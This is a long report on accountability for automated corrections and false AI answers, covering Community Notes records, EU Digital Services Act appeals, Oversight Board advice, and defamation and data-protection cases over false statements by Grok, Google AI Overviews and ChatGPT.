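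The rating process also failed. The cited page already contradicted the note when the eight raters voted, so those who voted "helpful" probably hadn't opened the page. The stored post shows that the author had the facts right originally and didn't edit the claim later. If the operator records that the note was false, X can tell the people who saw the note.

X's public data would show the note, the votes and the status changes, but not the old web page, the rejected draft or the reason for the deletion. Without those, an investigator would probably blame the wrong part of the system.

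### Privacy and retention

Publishing all of these records would harm people. A post can contain a face, an address or a medical detail, and its author may have deleted it for good reason. Coded names only partly protect raters, because a rater who mentions one vote in public may reveal the code and therefore all of the rater's other votes. The EU database avoids these problems by excluding personal data and content, but as a result nobody can use it to judge a removal. Appeal bodies face the same difficulty if a platform doesn't give them the disputed post.

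A platform could publish each version of the note, the coded ratings, the status history, the names of the model and operator, and the passage the note relies on. It could limit access to the stored post, the full source pages and the rejected drafts to vetted researchers and auditors.

Outsiders would then have to trust that nobody had altered the private part. Trujillo and colleagues suggest cryptographic hashes for transparency reports, and the same method would work here. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. If X published the hash with the note, an auditor could confirm a year later that the record was still the original. The hash would not prove that the record was complete or true when X made it.

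Outsiders also depend on how long such records are kept. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), people can search for a statement of reasons for 180 days and download it in daily files for 18 months, after which the files move to internal storage. The Commission's *Explore Data Overview* gives five years for the downloads. Someone investigating a removal from two years ago could still download the record under the five-year period, but not under the 18-month one.

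A note can stay visible for years after its status locks, so its record should last at least as long as the note does, and for some time after a withdrawal. Keeping the drafts would take little storage. The Community Writer drafted notes on about 240,000 posts in four weeks, and six 280-character drafts for each post would take up about 400 megabytes. Copies of videos and web pages take up far more space, so X could reasonably delete them after a few months if the draft never reached raters.

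## Appeals inside and outside the platform

A record of a decision helps the affected user only if someone who can change the decision reviews it. Suppose a platform's software removes the old flood video from the account of a user who posted it to warn others that it was misleading. In the EU, that user can object in several ways.

### From complaint to court

A user normally starts with the platform. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives people six months to complain, free of charge, about a removal, a loss of reach or income, or a suspended account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Small companies are exempt. Software may make the original decision and write the explanation, but it may not decide the complaint alone. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform must give reasons and promptly reverse any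 mistake it finds.

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, even if they haven't complained to the platform first. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine such bodies. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. The body applies the platform's own rules, so it can find that the company misread its policy on misleading media but can't change the policy.

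The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage with the body in good faith. The Commission originally proposed binding decisions, but several governments worried that these would make it harder to take a case to a judge.

On Meta's platforms, a user who has lost an internal appeal can appeal to the Oversight Board. The Board hears very few of the cases people send it. Meta has agreed to follow the Board's decisions on individual posts but treats its broader recommendations as advice.

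A user can go to court at any stage, and a court can bind the platform, but for most people a lawsuit over one video costs far more than the video is worth. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) describes a Dutch case in which X had shown a man's posts to fewer people. The judge held that this was a restriction of visibility under the Act, so X owed him a clear explanation. Techdirt objects that a platform can't quietly limit trolls' reach if it has to notify them.

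### How often platforms reverse themselves

Platforms have reversed almost 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, or 30 percent, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The press release, dated 17 February 2026, gives no exact start or end date for the count, describing the period only as "just two years" and as the time since the Act's application. The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024.

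Figures for shorter periods cover different sets of platforms. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes the Commission on late 2024, and *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for late 2025:

| Period | What the figure covers | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | Contested removals by TikTok and Meta | 16 million | 35% |
| Since the Act applied | All decisions appealed internally | 165 million | 30% |
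| Second half of 2025 | Complaints with a reported outcome | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

The mix of services and complaints differs from row to row, so the table doesn't show that moderation got worse. In the second half of 2025, the shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5 percent of contested decisions, TikTok 46.2 percent and YouTube 9.6 percent. YouTube also suspended users about 1.5 million times for making clearly unfounded complaints, which was over 90 percent of all such suspensions. It may receive unusually many unfounded complaints, or may dismiss valid ones too quickly.

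According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions doesn't comply with the Act. If complaining is needlessly difficult, some wrong removals never enter these statistics.

Those 45.3 million complaints come to about 246,000 a day. If each took a minute to review, about 510 people working eight-hour shifts every day could review them all. A minute is too short for a difficult case, and more people would complain if the process were easier, but the figure weakens the argument that no realistic workforce could review contested decisions one by one.

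### Rulings without the content

Very few disputes leave the platform. In the second half of 2025, users took 14,989 to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. Many went to a body in Dublin that covers Meta's platforms, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* counts more than 24,000 disputes received, about half of them within its scope, and more than 10,200 decisions:

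| Basis of the decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Did not receive the content and ruled for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the 2,907 cases it reviewed. If the Centre asks the platform for the content and receives nothing within 30 days, it may decide for the user by default. Including these defaults would raise the figure to 88 percent, but a default doesn't establish whether the post broke a rule.

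Account suspensions show how misleading the combined figure would be. The Centre saw the relevant content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, and it sided with the user in only 35 percent of those, the lowest rate of any category. About 5,000 of the defaults also seem to concern suspensions, and counting them as platform errors would make suspensions look like the category with the most errors.

Other high figures probably have the same problem. In the platforms' reports for late 2025, 85.5 percent of outside decisions went against them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* suggests that stronger cases may reach this stage or that platforms may judge their own decisions too leniently, but defaults could explain much of the gap. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report a similar 84.4 percent for User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. Among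 restricted-content cases where User Rights expected to see the content, it decided 66 percent without the necessary information.

YouTube defended its refusal to send content by telling Courthouse News that the Centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary for us to share the user data" (*EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, 2025). This is a reasonable concern, since a removed post can contain other people's personal details. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

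However, privacy can't explain most of the defaults. YouTube accounted for only 488 of the 12,400 eligible disputes, while Meta's platforms accounted for over 10,000. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find the content, which means they didn't have an adequate record of the decision.

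The 59 percent overturn rate also depends on who complains. Three campaign organisations supplied nearly half of the reviewed cases about content that platforms had left up, and the Centre agreed with them 68 percent of the time. The Centre also has an interest in attracting disputes. It started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board and now charges platforms a fee for each case, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*.

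### What a win is worth

A favourable ruling helps the user only if the platform acts on it. User Rights measured how often complainants got what they wanted, such as a restored post. The rate was 69 percent at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and below 7 percent at Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe told platforms of more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

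In 35.8 percent of the cases completed by User Rights, an outside complaints body, the platform corrected its decision after receiving the complaint and before any ruling. This share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another. Platforms may review outside complaints more carefully than those in the ordinary queue.

Most outside reviews come too late for a post about current events. The Centre took 65 days on average. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude and got it back in March. That delay is tolerable for a photograph, but it would make a flood warning useless.

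People who want a platform to remove abusive content must go through the same stages. HateAid (2025), a German campaign group, tested these stages on five large platforms with 301 reports of illegal content, 134 internal complaints and 50 outside proceedings. It warned that without clear standards and better supervision, the Act could fail to protect victims of online abuse.

### When the disputed act is a correction

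These routes offer much less to someone who objects to a note. The post that correctly told residents to boil their tap water stayed visible, but an AI-written note told readers it was wrong.

Articles 20 and 21 cover the restrictions for which a platform owes a statement of reasons. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* lists these as restrictions on visibility, payments, the service or the account. The platform must also have acted because it considered the content illegal or against its terms. An ordinary note doesn't hide content, and it labels a claim as misleading rather than as a breach of the rules.

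X could also argue that volunteers approve the notes and that the Act covers only moderation by the platform itself. This argument is less convincing for notes by the Community Writer, because X's software chooses the post and writes the text, and X's formula determines when raters have agreed.

The Commission's database points the other way on visibility, since the European Commission lists "Labelled content" among the visibility restrictions that platforms can report. But a field on a form can't settle what the law means, and in the database's early months only Facebook appeared to use it. An ordinary note is therefore probably not contestable under the Act, while measures that accompany a correction may be:

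| What the platform does | Can the user contest it under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Shows a note under an otherwise unchanged post | Probably not |
| Covers an image with a warning screen | Probably, if it acts under its rules |
| Shows the post to fewer people | Yes, if it acts under its rules |
| Stops paying the author for the post | Yes, if it acts under its rules |
| Leaves a misleading post without a note | No, but users can contest a refusal to remove the post |

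Lead Stories (2025), a fact-checking organisation, explains that Meta's fact-checking programme puts warning screens over images and videos that fact-checkers have labelled, and that users need several clicks to reach the explanation. Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about warning screens and reduced reach since March 2026, so some people whose posts were fact-checked may now be able to challenge the effects there. Meta could still argue that a "false" rating doesn't mean the post broke its rules.

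If notes replace fact-check labels, authors may lose a right of appeal along with the warning screen. In *From professional fact-checkers to the crowd*, Papathanasopoulou sees significant legal concerns under the Act in Meta's switch to notes.

The platforms' own procedures don't fill this gap. An author on X can report a note that breaks the site's rules or reply under the post. X has also let authors request additional review, which brings in more raters but doesn't require anyone to answer the author's evidence. In its published response to the Oversight Board on Community Notes, Meta explains how contributors approve notes but mentions no appeal for the post's author.

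Professional fact-checkers handle objections more directly. In Meta's programme, an author can correct the post or send evidence to the organisation that rated it, and an editor there can change the rating. The organisation is judging its own work, which is a weakness. But the author of the tap-water post could have sent an editor the city's text message and had the mistake corrected within the hour.

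X could offer something similar without overruling its raters. It could show the author's evidence beside the note on the rating form and ask people who had already voted to look again. Raters who had approved the tap-water note might then have changed their votes.

A missing correction is even harder to challenge, because nobody can demand a note. A user can ask for the misleading post to be removed instead, but such appeals often fail. The Centre reviewed 310 misinformation cases in which the platform had left the post up, and it disagreed with the platform in only 31 percent of them, compared with 70 percent for hate speech. It also upheld all 12 of the misinformation removals it reviewed. Platforms' rules usually prohibit only certain kinds of falsehood, so a post can be plainly false and still comply with them.

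Even a successful appeal may not get a post removed. In March 2026 the Centre told TikTok to take down a video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The video was still online in mid-April.

### What the Oversight Board wants

The Oversight Board accepts that platforms need automation to find harmful posts, but objects to letting software that handles context poorly make decisions without human review. During the war in Gaza, Meta lowered the confidence score at which its classifiers removed posts. One classifier removed footage of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital, and Meta's system automatically rejected the user's appeal based on the classifier's score. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act is meant to prevent this kind of automatic rejection.

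The Board wants platforms to tell users whether a person or software made a decision, and to let them explain what a post meant. Meta added an option to give this explanation when appealing. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals, and about 80 percent of the people appealing used the option. A third of those users said the post was a joke and a fifth said it was meant to raise awareness. Users want to give context, but these figures don't show how many were telling the truth or whether Meta's decisions improved.

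The Board has also advised on corrections. In November 2025, Meta asked it which countries to leave out when extending Community Notes beyond the United States. Meta did not ask whether notes should replace fact-checkers, and the Board made no recommendation on that in the opinion it published in March 2026. But the Board expressed serious doubts that notes could deal with harmful misinformation, because few appear and many come late.

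The Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict. It also told Meta to leave out, at least at first, repressive countries and those with a history of large disinformation networks. It urged extreme caution where people disagree along several lines at once, such as religion, language and caste, because a formula that measures one kind of disagreement could allow a note to be published that most groups like and a minority finds harmful. It asked Meta to report every six months on how it applied these criteria.

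In *Community Notes PAO*, its June response to this policy advisory opinion, Meta promised to implement the recommendation "in part". Meta said it would consider the criteria and discuss with the Board what form the reports should take. It also described notes as "separate from, and not a replacement for our content moderation".

On 9 September Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending its fact-checking programme there, but gave no end date. The next day the Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement, pointing out that they often rely on fact-checks, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). AFP, which supplied the story, takes part in the programme and so has a stake in its continuation.

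Meta's test countries include Nicaragua and Venezuela, which is hard to reconcile with the advice on repressive countries. Contributors need protection from retaliation during a test as well as after a full launch.

### Whether one ruling changes the system

Some Board cases have led to changes well beyond the disputed post, including the new appeal option. But appeals can succeed repeatedly without anyone fixing the cause. In a case from Colombia, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of prohibited images, and Meta's software then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 percent won, but Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

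Meta would have caught this much earlier with a simple rule, such as suspending an entry in the bank and sending it to a specialist to check once 10 of the first 12 appeals against it succeed.

Rulings by outside appeals bodies could reveal similar patterns. Hughes (2026) argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that these rulings show regulators and campaigners where moderation repeatedly fails. Hughes runs one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, but the argument holds for a group like digiQ in Slovakia, which won 84 percent of its reviewed cases, most of them about hate speech in Slovak. A platform could use those cases to test its Slovak classifier, but not to estimate how much hate speech the classifier misses overall.

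The fees give platforms little reason to implement the rulings of outside dispute bodies. These bodies decided 6,641 disputes against the largest platforms in the second half of 2025. If the platforms had lost every case and paid an assumed €100 for each, they would have paid about €660,000 in total, which is trivial for businesses of their size. Pressure from regulators is more promising, because the Act names implementing these rulings as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create.

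According to a commentary in Just Security, a law and policy site, the Board acts as a check on platform power "to a meaningful extent". The cartoon case supports that view, since Meta has to comply when the Board orders it to restore a drawing. But the Latin American tests show the limits of that check, because Meta can drop its fact-checkers even if the Board advises it to keep them.

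## When the automated tool itself states something false

Unlike AI-written notes on X, most automated answers reach readers without anyone's approval. Grok replies in public when users ask it whether a post is true. Google puts AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results, and phones shorten news alerts. People can find and correct a false statement from these tools only after someone has read it.

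### How often automated answers are wrong

The largest recent test by news organisations is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, the journalists used the free versions and judged 2,709 answers. Of these, 45 percent had at least one significant problem and 81 percent a problem of some kind.

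Neither figure is an error rate, because sourcing was the biggest weakness and an answer with a missing or misleading citation can still be true. The EBU found major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20 percent of answers, which is the closest figure to an error rate. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent.

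The broadcasters have a stake in the result because assistants compete with them for audiences. The figures are also more than a year old. DW reported that an earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found significant problems in more than half of the answers it checked, so the tools were probably already improving.

A newer but much smaller test gave better results. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled it, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. The chatbots debunked most of the other stories too, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots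 would handle foreign propaganda*). The summaries' errors are more worrying because people get the summaries without asking for them. Thirty questions are too few to establish an error rate, since even a chatbot that got all 30 right could be wrong on up to about 10 percent of such questions.

### From a false search answer to a court order

In one well-documented case, a court had to order a correction. On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher and the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview described the company as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed fraud and included advice for readers on what to do. Nobody had accused the publisher of any of this. The software had confused it and a related company with other firms.

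PPC Land gives the sequence from the court record:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | First search returns the false answer |
| 26 January | Second search returns a similar one |
| Before 10 February | The publishers send Google a formal legal warning |
| 10 February | Third search still returns much the same answer |
| 28 May | The Munich Regional Court orders Google to stop making the claims |

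The order came 128 days after the first search. Google plans to appeal and calls the errors narrow and specific, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. The errors were narrow in that they concerned two companies and one kind of search, but the false answer still came back after Google had the exact search and a lawyer's letter.

### Why a model's answer can't be corrected like an article

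An online newspaper article is a single page, so when an editor changes a false sentence and adds a dated note explaining what was wrong, everyone who opens the page afterwards sees the correction. Many newsrooms do this under a written policy, and the International Fact-Checking Network requires its members to have one.

A language model writes a new answer each time someone asks a question. The answer depends on the wording of the question, the pages the software retrieves, the version of the model and, in part, chance. If an editor corrected one answer, the next reader would still get a new one, which might contain the same mistake.

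In August 2025, users asked Grok about a photograph of a starving nine-year-old girl in Gaza, and it replied that the picture had been taken in Yemen seven years earlier. An AFP photographer had taken it in Gaza days before. AFP reported that Grok eventually acknowledged the mistake when users challenged it, but the admission affected only that conversation. The next day, Grok gave the Yemen answer again.

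### Repairing an answer step by step

Fixing a false answer starts with a report, which needs to include the exact question, the full answer, the time and the product. A complaint like "Your chatbot is lying about me" gives an engineer very little to reproduce. Detailed reports also matter later in court. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sent Google's legal department two letters about false statements, but the judge in his case has not seen them and doesn't know which statements they identified.

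Someone then has to decide how urgent the case is. A false claim that a living person committed a crime should be handled before a wrong release date for a film, and an error that recurs should be handled before one that nobody can reproduce. The toolkit that BBC/EBU researchers published alongside the broadcasters' study helps to classify the fault, which matters because different faults have different causes and need different repairs. The types it lists include invented sources, wrong attribution, excessive confidence and answers that change with the wording of the question.

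While engineers look for the cause, the company can block the false answer. It can suppress the summary for one search, stop the model from writing about one person, or switch off a whole feature. Users can easily get around a narrow block by rewording the question, but a broader block also removes correct answers. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it had to write certain names, including Brian Hood. ChatGPT had earlier described Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal when he was a whistleblower. The block stopped the false claim, but it also stopped ChatGPT from writing about anyone named Brian Hood.

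The lasting repair depends on where the mistake came from:

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| A web page the software retrieved is wrong | Ask its publisher to correct it, and stop retrieving it until then |
| The software mixed up two people or companies | Make it check more details than the name before it combines sources |
| The model produces the claim without any source | Retrain it, or require a source for claims of that kind |

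James Keene's complaint against Google probably belongs in the middle row. Keene went undercover in prison for the FBI, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Much of the false description fits Larry Hall, the prisoner he was sent to befriend. According to Keene, the Wikipedia article cited in the answer did not contain the claim, so correcting Wikipedia wouldn't have helped.

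Keene's case also shows why someone has to keep checking. He says he complained twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that the claim about a life sentence reappeared in an AI Overview on 15 June 2026. Google has not yet answered these allegations in court.

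One answer without the error is very little evidence that a model has stopped making it. If the model still gives the false answer in 5 percent of runs, a tester who asks 20 times has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no error. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent, and the tester needs to repeat them with other wordings and after every update to the model.

The last step is to tell the people who saw the mistake, and companies seem to do this least. A chatbot with user accounts could put a notice in the old conversation. A search engine could notify people who were signed in. Both would need logs of who received which answer, which the company might otherwise delete for privacy reasons. X could extend its alerts about posts that receive Community Notes to false replies from Grok.

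### What Apple did

Apple chose the broadest kind of block after its iPhone software misreported the news in December 2024. The software condensed accurate BBC News alerts into a summary that falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. The summary carried the BBC's name, but the BBC couldn't correct it because Apple's software had generated it on people's phones.

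The BBC complained, and further errors followed. In January 2025 Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps and put its remaining summaries in italics so users could tell them apart from the original text. Later that year it brought news summaries back as an option with a warning.

Newsrooms rarely stop publishing over one false sentence. But Apple could not review each summary on millions of phones, and it had no evidence that the next one would be right. Suspending the summaries was sensible, and users lost little because they could still read the original alerts. However, it did not help people who had already read that Mangione was dead or wounded. Many readers also miss a newsroom's correction because they never return to the page, but the correction leaves a public statement of what was wrong.

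### American defamation law

Someone who loses customers or a reputation to a false answer may want compensation as well as a repair. American courts have decided little so far:

| Case | What the tool allegedly stated | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host was accused of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | The state attorney general had sued a solar company | Filed in March 2025, with no reported judgment |
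| Starbuck v. Meta | Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Starbuck committed sexual assault and other crimes | Google lost its motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Keene was serving life for murder | Part of the case survived in September 2026; Keene amended his complaint in October |

Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports only that Starbuck dropped his case against Meta. TechYes, a technology site, adds that Meta had settled and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot. The site also reports that, as of autumn 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. None of the rulings above has done so since.

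A person who sues for defamation must show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement about them to somebody else, and that the defendant was at fault. One other reader is enough for publication, but proving that someone else read the statement can be hard when every answer is private and the company holds the logs.

The fullest ruling so far comes from a Delaware judge, Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck listed 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including a conviction for assault and an abusive marriage to a woman who doesn't exist. As evidence that others had read such statements, he cited two people who had asked him about them and a figure of 2,843,917 users, which Google's own AI had produced. Google objected that Starbuck could not claim the AI routinely produced falsehoods and also rely on it for this figure. Adams let the figure stand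 for now, because at this stage a claim in Delaware only has to be possible, not probable.

The figure is poor evidence because a chatbot can't normally look up who has received its answers, and language models often invent precise numbers. Google's logs should settle the matter.

Fault is harder to prove. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In mid-2026, the US Supreme Court declined to revisit this rule, according to Masnick on Techdirt. A program has no knowledge in this sense, so a court looks for the people at the company who were responsible for the statement and asks what they knew. Private individuals and businesses usually need to prove only negligence.

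The radio host Mark Walters lost partly on that point. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it wrongly described Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe the answer, OpenAI had displayed warnings, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false.

Starbuck's case differs because he had warned Google. He posted complaints to the company and its executives in December 2023 and February 2024, and his two letters reached its lawyers before any of the 22 statements. Adams accepted that this could support a finding of actual malice if the right people at Google knew of the falsehoods and could have acted but did not. Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* supports the same principle. A company could be liable even under the strict standard if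 it learns that its software regularly repeats a specific falsehood about someone and takes no prompt and reasonable steps.

This seems the fairest basis for liability, because no company can prevent every false sentence, but it can act on a precise complaint. But the meaning of "reasonable steps" is still unsettled. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, and Adams found no rule requiring Starbuck to do so at this stage.

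Starbuck also alleges that Google engineered its AI to be biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and he cites the AI's own output as a confession. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) repeats the judge's word for this allegation, "sensational". Google accuses Starbuck of misusing developer tools to provoke hallucinations. Unless internal documents support the confession, it deserves no more weight than the user count, because models often generate answers that match what the question suggests.

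Wolf River Electric may find it easiest to win damages. PPC Land reports that customers cancelled contracts with the Minnesota company and told it they had read on Google about a government lawsuit against it. No such lawsuit existed. If the customers confirm this, Wolf River can show that readers believed the claim and that it lost money as a result, neither of which Walters could show. A court may also treat Wolf River as a private business, in which case negligence would be enough to establish fault.

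### Disclaimers

Google argued in Keene's case that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The court found a dispute over whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. Adams also would not consider Google's disclaimers yet, since nobody had shown which users saw which wording. OpenAI succeeded with this argument only after both sides had gathered evidence about what the journalist had seen.

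A general warning that AI makes mistakes is a weak defence because readers still don't know which sentence is wrong. Companies also promote these tools as a way to get answers, and few people check those answers. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

### Section 230

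Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service, or one of its users, as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why people in the United States can rarely sue a platform over a post. The protection doesn't cover anyone who helped create the information.

In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer explain why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The law covers information provided by someone else, and when a model invents a criminal record, no one else has provided it. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, so Judge Adams had no reason to rule on it. A harder case is an AI summary that accurately repeats a false newspaper story. The falsehood comes from someone else, and a company could argue that its software only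 condensed it. No leading appeal ruling has settled whether Section 230 applies in such cases.

### European law

The Munich judges treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement because the software had combined material from several sources into an answer that none of them contained. Their reasoning did not depend on anyone's state of mind. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for DW that the court rejected this argument because the overview was a complete statement that readers could understand without clicking on anything. The court also ordered Google to pay 80 percent of the costs.

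According to JetStream, a security company, the court also refused Google the protection that the Digital Services Act gives to hosts of other people's content. An ordinary search engine can often wait for a complaint before it removes a result. If the appeal court upholds the Munich approach, the operator of an AI summary couldn't wait for a complaint and could face a court order over the first false answer. The ruling is a temporary injunction and doesn't settle whether Google owes damages.

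A Hamburg court had taken a similar view in September 2025, when it issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely stated on X that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. Grok's replies appear under its own account, so xAI can't easily present them as someone else's speech.

People, though not companies, can also use the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase false data without delay. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under this rule. In 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block answers about him but not correct that one fact. In 2025 it complained that ChatGPT had falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, as the murderer of two of his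 sons. The answer included his real home town and the correct number of children, which made it more believable.

ChatGPT later began to search the web to answer such questions and stopped repeating the story about Holmen. noyb objects that the false information may still be inside the model. Whether a model "contains" personal data at all is disputed, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that the answer depends on the model. No published decision on either complaint appears to have settled what OpenAI must do. Where the falsehood is stored should matter little to Holmen, as long as ChatGPT doesn't repeat it.

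### Who answers for a false note

Community Notes involves more people. In a hypothetical case, a customer in Ohio recommends a bakery in a post and praises its owner's honesty. An AI writer proposes a note saying that the owner has a conviction for tax fraud, and links to a court record about another woman with the same name. Fourteen raters approve the note, and it appears. The owner reports it to X and emails the person who runs the AI writer, attaching proof that she is not the woman in the record. That person deletes the note three days later, but by then two clients have cancelled.

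| Possible defendant | What they did | Main obstacle for the owner in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the AI writer | Submitted the note and left it up after her email | May be hard to identify, or have no money |
| Maker of the model | Supplied software that confused two people | Did not choose the post or submit the note |
| Platform | Scored the note and displayed it | Section 230 |
| Raters | Voted "helpful" | Wrote nothing, are anonymous and may have Section 230 protection as users |

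The operator is the most natural defendant because it chose the model, ran it and sent its text to be published. "The software wrote it" is a poor excuse. The owner is probably a private figure and would need to prove negligence. An operator looks careless if its software accuses someone of a crime without comparing a birth date or address, and worse if it then ignores proof of the error for three days. The operator could reply that raters were supposed to catch such errors, but a newspaper reporter who invents a conviction is still responsible for it even if an editor should have caught it.

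The model maker is less directly involved in the harm and could argue that it delivered a draft to a developer who had agreed to check it. The article in Reason suggests that private figures might recover proven losses from an AI company for negligent design, but the owner would need to show a reasonable design that would have avoided the mistake. If the model summarised a record correctly and the operator's code matched that record to the wrong woman, the maker has done nothing wrong.

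X would rely on Section 230 and probably win if an outsider ran the AI writer. Courts have long applied the law even to platforms that ignored a complaint. *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a Delaware case in which the court threw out claims that platforms should have monitored or blocked a user's messages. The owner could argue that X's formula selected the note and that "Currently Rated Helpful" is X's own endorsement. That argument is creative, but choosing which of other people's statements to show is close to what Section 230 was written to protect. The outcome may also depend on the state. According to Goldman's blog, the highest court in Massachusetts severely limited the law's reach there in 2026.

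The position is very different if the Community Writer produced the note. X then runs the AI writer, publishes the result and uses a Grok model from a company under the same ownership, so it can't easily describe the text as information from somebody else. Volunteers approved the note but did not write it. No court has ruled on such a case, and because the Community Writer produces a large share of visible notes, this is the most important open question about who is responsible for them.

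Suing the raters would be unattractive and mostly unfair. A vote that a note is helpful isn't a statement that the owner committed fraud. Even a person who knowingly republishes others' work can have protection. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog describes a Texas case in which the court applied Section 230 to a website that republished newspaper articles. Raters who knew the note was false and organised votes for it would deserve less sympathy, but the owner would first have to identify them.

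In the EU, X could claim the protection for hosts if an outsider wrote the note, but could lose that protection if it knew of the clearly false accusation and failed to act promptly. Under the Munich reasoning, X would probably be directly responsible for a Community Writer note. The owner could also demand a correction under the GDPR from whoever decides how and why her data are used, which could include both the operator and X.

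### Whether many hands leave no one responsible

Community Notes can seem to divide a decision among so many people that nobody has to answer for it. The operator couldn't publish without the raters, the raters trusted the source, and X has promised not to edit notes, so each can point to someone else.

But the number of participants affects a claim's chance of success less than it seems to. Walters sued one company over one answer to one reader and still lost, because he couldn't prove fault or harm. The bakery owner could sue four defendants and has a better case than Walters did, at least against the operator. Courts can also hold several people responsible for the same injury, so one person's carelessness doesn't excuse another's.

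Division causes two problems. It separates knowledge of the error from the power to fix it, because the owner may complain to X, but only the operator can delete the note without overriding the raters. It can also leave the legal responsibility with a hobbyist who can't pay, while Section 230 protects the company that profits from the system.

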